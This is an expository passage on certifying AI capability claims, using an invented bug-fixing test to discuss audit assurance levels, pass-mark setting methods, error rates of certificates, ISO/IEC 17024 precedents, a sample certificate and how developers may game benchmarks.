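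According to UK AISI, the network's members agree that evaluators should state their objectives before they begin, report each evaluation separately, include uncertainty estimates, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. A rigid template fits some tests badly, but a loose one lets evaluators omit the inconvenient parts.

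Common practice is also easy to correct. If NIST recommends a poor way of reporting uncertainty, it can publish a revision, and evaluators who kept their data can recalculate. Withdrawing a certificate that buyers have written into contracts is much harder. The weakness of this approach is that it can continue indefinitely without anyone rejecting a bad test. Better reports make such a test easier to recognise, but neither the drafts nor the network's guidance makes anyone responsible for rejecting it.

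In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that governments should move faster. He set up NIST's AI centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. He says AI capabilities are growing much faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and wants consistent testing against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Public tests would let outsiders find faulty tasks, an advantage over a sequestered testbed, but would also let developers train on the tasks. Publishing the method, the blueprint and a set of retired tasks, while keeping the current tasks private, could allow some outside scrutiny and limit that training. Taylor also wants the tools to include formal reasoning checks. These suit mathematical proofs, which a program can verify step by step, better than bug fixes, which a maintainer might dislike for several reasons.

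### The case for graded assurance now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to begin auditing before every method is ready. It argues that people already rely on AI for important decisions, yet AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The researchers think publishing more information would not be enough, because much of what matters is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries have a mixed record of checking their own work. The researchers therefore want independent auditors to have deep access and each audit to state how much confidence it deserves.

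They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can find | What they can miss | Feasible by (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks through its programming interface, with a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation, and any concealment | Already |
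| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with partial access to the system's internals, and with documents and staff | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside their sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
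| AAL-4, very high | Verify systems, hardware and governance continuously, through several independent teams | Deliberate deception | Little of importance, if it works as intended | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the lowest level, as a baseline for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think lower levels are appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 is suitably modest and makes the limits of the search clear. In it, auditors with three weeks and access through an interface report finding no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

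This answers part of UK AISI's objection, because an auditor can report limited confidence instead of having to either call a system safe or say nothing. But the levels mainly grade how much auditors see and how little they have to take on trust, and do not grade the tests. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's evaluations to confirm that it carried them out as described. If the company had used the spoiled bug-fixing test, the auditors would also get 85% and truthfully confirm the result, which in ISO/IEC 17025's terms would verify the method without validating it.

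The researchers want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and to protect the construct validity of evaluations, but they do not explain how much evidence of validity each assurance level requires. A certifier who adopted their scheme for the bug-fixing test would need to report both the audit's assurance level and the gates the test had passed. If the test had passed only the first gate, buyers could learn a lot about the company from an AAL-3 audit but very little about its system's ability to fix bugs.

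Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but some of their employers might gain work if audits became normal. The paper notes that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, has tried to limit the conflict of interest. MINT Research reports that it took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. Few evaluators could afford that policy without other funding, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

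These positions conflict less for a narrow capability than for safety. A team can publish a well-described bug-fixing score with its margin of error without contradicting UK AISI's argument, and common reporting rules would make that score more useful. The disagreement is mainly over what to do when a weak assurance might do harm. Even a limited audit helps a buyer who would otherwise rely on advertising, but it could be worse than none if it clears a dangerous system that a government would otherwise keep off the market.

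Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, supervised by a body modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. For capability certificates, the body would also need the power to examine the tests themselves and reject bad ones.

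## Setting a pass mark, limiting the certificate and withdrawing it

The invented bug-fixing test has had a proposed pass mark of 80% from the start, but nobody has yet given a reason for it. The evidence so far concerns what a score means, not whether it is high enough, which depends on what a firm does with the fixes. A firm whose developers review every fix might gain from a system that fixes 70% of its bugs, while one that releases fixes unreviewed might find 95% too low.

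Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, call the choice of pass mark a policy decision rather than a calculation, because there is usually no outside criterion to show that one mark is more correct than another. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, say that even perfectly trained judges would not find a "true" mark, and that equally competent panels are likely to choose different ones. Changing the method also tends to change the mark, according to *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (2017). A certifier can still defend its choice if it records who the judges were, what they assumed and which mistakes they most wanted to avoid.

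### Three ways to find a mark

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is probably the most common way to set a pass mark for professional examinations. The certifier recruits perhaps 10 to 15 people who know the work, and they agree on a description of the borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass. For each task, each judge estimates the probability that such a candidate would succeed. The judges discuss the tasks they disagree on, often look at how real candidates did, and revise their estimates. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across judges is the recommended pass mark.

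Suppose twelve developers expect a borderline system to fix 88% of wrong results, 84% of crashes, 66% of multi-file faults and 70% of package conflicts. With the blueprint's weights, the mark is 81%:

0.45 × 88 + 0.25 × 84 + 0.15 × 66 + 0.15 × 70 = 81

This assumes that the judges know what borderline candidates can do. Teachers and supervisors have met plenty of them, but few people have as much experience of borderline AI systems. In NIST's study, difficulty labels were a poor guide to models' results. The developers do know which bugs a useful system has to fix and how many failures a firm would tolerate, so the certifier could ask them to set a requirement instead of predicting how a borderline system would perform. They should also try to fix some of the bugs before seeing the known fixes, because Zieky and Perie warn that questions can look easier to judges who have the answers.

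The bookmark method starts from test results, which analysts use to order the tasks by difficulty with item response theory. Each judge reads the tasks from easiest to hardest and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate would stop being likely to succeed. Analysts then convert the bookmark into an ability level, and that into a pass mark. "Likely" usually means a 67% chance, but some programmes use 50%. Suppose 100 of the 200 tasks have a difficulty of −1, 60 have a difficulty of 0 and 40 have a difficulty of 1, all with a slope of 1, and the judges place the bookmark at the end of the middle group. At 50%, the borderline ability is 0 and the pass mark is 57%. At 67%, the ability is about 0.69 and the pass mark is 71%. Judges should move their bookmarks when the definition of "likely" changes, but if they don't, switching from the 50% convention to the 67% one raises the pass mark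 by 14 points.

For AI, the weak assumption is again that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. A system that lacks only the skill of tracing faults across files may fail tasks that need it and still pass harder ones, so no single bookmark describes what it can do. The order is also based on past systems and may not hold for a new kind of model.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges who have not seen the scores sort real candidates into qualified and unqualified. Analysts then work out what share is qualified at each score and smooth out the irregularities that small numbers produce. A natural choice for the pass mark is the score at which half the candidates are qualified. Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest rationale, and it is the only one they describe that lets a certifier estimate how often each kind of wrong decision occurs. Fabrey and colleagues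 say certifiers of people rarely use it because an outside criterion is often missing or expensive.

AI is easier to test than people in this respect, because a firm can give a system real bugs on any day. Suppose the certifier counts a system as qualified if developers accept at least 55% of its fixes. In the invented field study, the formula 0.8 × score − 8 predicted the percentage accepted, and was typically off by 9 points. If that line is exact and the errors are normally distributed, half of the systems that score about 79% would be qualified. But the study had only 12 systems, and Zieky and Perie suggest aiming for at least 100 candidates in each group. A team could reach that number by testing the same few models in many harnesses, but these would not be independent candidates.

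The team would do best to rely mainly on the contrasting-groups method and use the Angoff panel as a check. Here the two methods give similar pass marks, 79% and 81%. If the marks had been 15 points apart, the team would have needed to find out whether the judges had misunderstood the work or the field study had misrepresented it.

### What a wrong certificate costs

Even a well-chosen mark lets some inadequate systems through. Suppose that developers submit 100 systems and 30 of them meet the requirement. The test passes 90% of those 30, and wrongly passes 15% of the other 70. On average it issues 27 correct certificates and 10.5 wrong ones, so 28% of the certificates are wrong. In general:

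share of certificates that are wrong = (1 − *q*)*f* / [*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

Here *q* is the share of submitted systems that meet the requirement, *s* is the share of those that pass, and *f* is the share of the rest that pass. The share of certificates that are wrong depends on *q*, though a buyer who hears that the test wrongly passes 15% of inadequate systems may assume it is also 15%. With this test, 10% of certificates would be wrong if 60 of the 100 systems met the requirement, and 60% would be wrong if only 10 did.

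Raising the pass mark prevents some wrong certificates, but more good systems are refused. The figures below are also invented. The last three columns add up the harm, counting each wrongly refused system as 1 and each wrong certificate as 1, 2 or 5.

| Pass mark | Correct certificates | Wrong certificates | Good systems refused | Harm if a false pass costs 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
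| 80% | 27 | 10.5 | 3 | **13.5** | 24 | 55.5 |
| 85% | 18 | 3.5 | 12 | 15.5 | **19** | 29.5 |
| 90% | 12 | 0.7 | 18 | 18.7 | 19.4 | **21.5** |

The best of the three marks rises from 80% to 85% to 90% as false passes become more harmful. Zieky and Perie give the matching rule for contrasting groups. If a false pass is twice as bad as a false fail, the mark should be the score at which 67% of candidates are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, the score at which 75% are. On the field study's line, those marks are about 84% and 86%. The original system, which scored 85%, would pass at the first mark and fail at the second, so the decision depends on a judgement of harm that further testing could not supply. Neither buyers nor developers should set the ratio alone, because false passes mostly harm buyers and false fails mostly harm developers.

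A certifier that requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 80% has in effect already raised its pass mark. On the 200-task test, that rule required 174 passes, or 87%. Raising the mark again for the same risk would count that risk twice.

The certifier also has to decide whether strength on simple faults can make up for weakness on complicated ones. Zieky and Perie call scoring compensatory if it allows this, and conjunctive if it requires a pass on each part. The original system fixed 90% of the simpler faults and 73% of the complicated ones, so it clears 80% overall but not on both parts. Conjunctive scoring protects buyers with many complicated faults, but it puts more weight on the shorter part of the test, where chance matters more. If we ignore related bugs, a system with a true fix rate of 85% on both kinds would clear 80% overall about 98% of the time, but on both parts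 only about 85% of the time.

### When a human baseline helps

Certifiers may be tempted to choose a pass mark by comparing the system with people, and this comparison is necessary if the certificate's claim mentions people. It can also show that a mark is unrealistic. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a certifier that demanded 90% acceptance from AI would require more than the projects' own contributors achieved.

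The usual human baselines are a poor basis for setting a pass mark. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that most claims of "super-human" performance lack adequate support. They built a checklist from research on measurement, applied it to 115 human baselines, and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

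A small human sample can by itself make a comparison between a system and people unreliable. Suppose five junior developers attempt the bug-fixing tasks and solve 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of junior developers in general runs from about 45% to 75%. A system that scored 70% would beat the average of these five, but the certifier could not conclude that it was better than junior developers as a group.

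*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and justify another point of comparison. These rules would also suit the bug-fixing test.

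Even a good human baseline is not enough to set the pass mark. A junior developer who cannot fix a bug will often say so, whereas a system may hand over a faulty fix that takes an hour to catch, so equal success rates can have different consequences for a firm. A system that performs worse than an expert can also still be dangerous if it is available to thousands of people who have no expert to ask.

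### The precedent in certifying people

The closest formal precedent for this is ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. ISO (2026) published the third edition in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition. A product certifier would normally work under ISO/IEC 17065, but ISO/IEC 17024 is more useful here because it has rules for the examination itself. The clauses below follow the draft that ISO (2025) circulated in February 2025. The published edition has the same sections, though its wording may differ.

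| Clause | Requirement for certifying people | Equivalent for the bug-fixing test |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1.4 | Verify that each assessment is fair, valid and reliable | Check the evidence for the test before issuing anything |
| 9.3.1 | Keep examinations comparable in content and difficulty, including the validity of pass and fail decisions | Link each new set of tasks to the old one |
| 9.3.5 | Reaffirm fairness, validity and reliability at justified intervals, and correct any faults | Revalidate on a schedule |
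| 9.4.4 | Keep examiners and trainers out of the certification decision | Keep the test team and the developer out of it |
| 9.6.3 | Justify the interval before recertification, considering risk and changes in technology | Set a short expiry date |

Most of these requirements are long established. The 2012 text, which BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17024:2012* (2022) reproduces for the Bahamas, already required periodic rechecks and valid pass decisions. It also required certifiers to verify that assessments were fair and valid, to which the draft added "reliable". None of these clauses sets a minimum level of validity or reliability, so a certifier that complies must still decide how much evidence is enough.

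Certifying a model differs from certifying a person in several ways. A certified person remains the same person and usually loses skills slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight under the same name. A mistaken certificate for a person affects that person's clients, but one for a model affects every customer, because they all run copies with the same faults. Certifiers may also consider a person's work experience and professional development when they renew a certificate, and a new model has neither.

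Test security also differs between people and models. Under ISO's draft, candidates sign an agreement not to disclose the questions. When a certifier tests a model through its developer's interface, the developer may receive every task as the test runs, so the agreement has to bind the developer. However, unlike a person, an unchanged model does not learn from repeated attempts, so a certifier can retest it as often as needed.

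The standard could apply to the people who test AI systems. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts about AI assurance, the work of checking and reporting whether AI systems are trustworthy. They found support for certifying practitioners but disagreement over who should do it, and some interviewees doubted that certification would improve the work enough.

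### What the certificate should contain

ISO's draft requires a certificate to name its holder, issuer and scheme, and to state its scope, limitations, effective date and expiry date. An AI certificate needs more detail on what the certifier tested. The bug-fixing team is not ready to issue one. But suppose it later limits its claim to the two simpler kinds of fault, builds a new test of 400 tasks from 40 repositories, passes every gate and sets a new pass mark of 85%. A defensible certificate, with every detail invented, might then read as follows.

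| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | PatchBot 2.1, model build 4417, in harness 1.6 with default settings |
| Claim | Fixes reported bugs of two kinds in unfamiliar Python software without human help: wrong results from one function, and crashes on unusual input |
| Conditions | One attempt of up to two hours per bug, with a command line and no internet access; a developer reviews each fix before release |
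| Result | 364 of 400 tasks (91%), with a 95% interval from 87% to 95% that allows for related bugs |
| Repeatability | 83% of tasks solved in all five runs |
| Pass mark | 85%, chosen on the judgement that a false pass costs twice as much as a false fail |
| Outside the test | Firms in the field study accepted 52% to 78% of the fixes from systems with similar scores |
| Exclusions | Faults that span several files, package conflicts, security audits, new features, other languages, tidiness of the code, and release without review |
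| Test | Version 2, with the date and reviewer of each gate |
| Validity | 1 March to 31 August 2027, unless the certifier suspends or withdraws it earlier; current status on a public register |

The certificate should state its exclusions as prominently as its claim, because a buyer is more likely to be misled by an unstated limit than by an imprecise score. The six-month term is a judgement, and a developer may find it too short. The certifier could allow longer if the developer promised not to change the build, but even then the test might stop being informative before the system changed.

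### Retesting, revalidation and withdrawal

Some events cast doubt on the system and others on the test, and the certifier should say in advance how it will respond to each.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, the harness or the default settings | Retest the system; the old certificate does not cover the new version |
| The provider sends some requests to a smaller model to save money | Suspend, then retest what customers actually receive |
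| Firms accept clearly fewer fixes than the certificate indicates | Retest on fresh tasks; if the score holds, revalidate the link between scores and outcomes |
| Tasks or answers leak | Stop using the affected tasks, and retest systems that might have seen them |
| An audit finds faulty checks | Repair the checks, regrade saved attempts and reissue results |
| Leading systems approach the ceiling, or a new kind of system arrives | Revalidate the test before issuing more certificates |
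| Firms' own bugs no longer resemble the blueprint | Revise the blueprint and set the mark again |

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024 obliges certified people to report without delay anything that might affect their ability to meet the requirements. An AI developer should have the same duty for each change it makes. The 2012 edition also allows steps short of withdrawal, which would be useful here. The certifier can suspend a certificate while it investigates, and can then withdraw it or reduce its scope. The holder must stop promoting the certificate while it is suspended.

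Faults in the test are awkward to handle because the certificate holders did nothing wrong. If an audit found that 12 of the 400 tasks accepted broken fixes, PatchBot would at worst fall from 364 passes to 352, or 88%, and keep its certificate. A rival with 345 passes could fall to 333, or 83%, and lose a certificate that its contracts already depended on. The certifier needs written terms for such cases before it issues any certificates, or it will be tempted to overlook small faults.

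The certifier will not hear about most failures unless buyers can look for and report them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI licence offered to a law school that prohibited any "test or review" of the product, until the restriction was removed late in negotiations. US federal agencies, by contrast, must keep monitoring high-impact AI after deploying it, and their contracts must allow them to test it. A certifier could make a similar right for buyers a condition of the certificate.

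### How developers respond to a certificate

Once a pass affects sales, developers will train towards it. This may make the models better at the work itself, as coaching can for pupils. But a developer can also reach the mark by fitting a model to the style of the tasks or to patterns in the hidden checks. In the earlier calculation, suppose such training raised the share of inadequate systems that pass from 15% to 40%, with the tasks unchanged. About half the certificates would then be wrong, with 28 wrong and 27 correct.

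*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) collects examples of this kind of pressure. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, but neither it nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI released its o3 model. Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. Branford and Kraft also report a belief that developers tailor systems to SWE-bench, though the evidence for this is thinner, and they concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove. A certifier can take precautions without proving it. The Llama case alone is a good reason to test the build that customers can buy, preferably through an ordinary account.

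Resubmission is a less obvious problem because it gives an inadequate system more chances to pass. If such a system has a 15% chance of passing and its developer makes five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 56%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some of a test's errors favour the same system every time, but the certifier should still limit attempts and publish how many each developer made.

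The other safeguards have costs of their own:

- Private tasks make it harder to train on the answers, at the price of outside scrutiny. The certifier may also have to run the model on its own machines, which a developer may refuse to allow.
- Rotation limits the damage from a leak. Replacing 140 tasks a year would mean writing about 154 if reviewers rejected them at the original rate, and each replacement adds some error to the link between years.
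- Monitoring of real fixes is hard to game, because a developer would have to satisfy the firms themselves. It is slow, it exposes firms' code and records, and acceptance rates can fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

Branford and Kraft argue that the rewards of benchmarking already go mostly to well-funded laboratories. A certificate with high fees and frequent retests would add to that advantage. Charging small developers less would help, provided the subsidy did not come from the large developers whose systems the certifier judges.

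The loss of outside scrutiny is the hardest drawback to accept, since outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro. Confidential reviewers can replace some of that scrutiny, but the certifier chooses them. Publishing tasks helps more if the certifier does it as soon as it retires them, while certificates based on them are still in force, because critics who find a fault can then get a certificate corrected or withdrawn. Once those certificates expire, critics can only help improve the next test.
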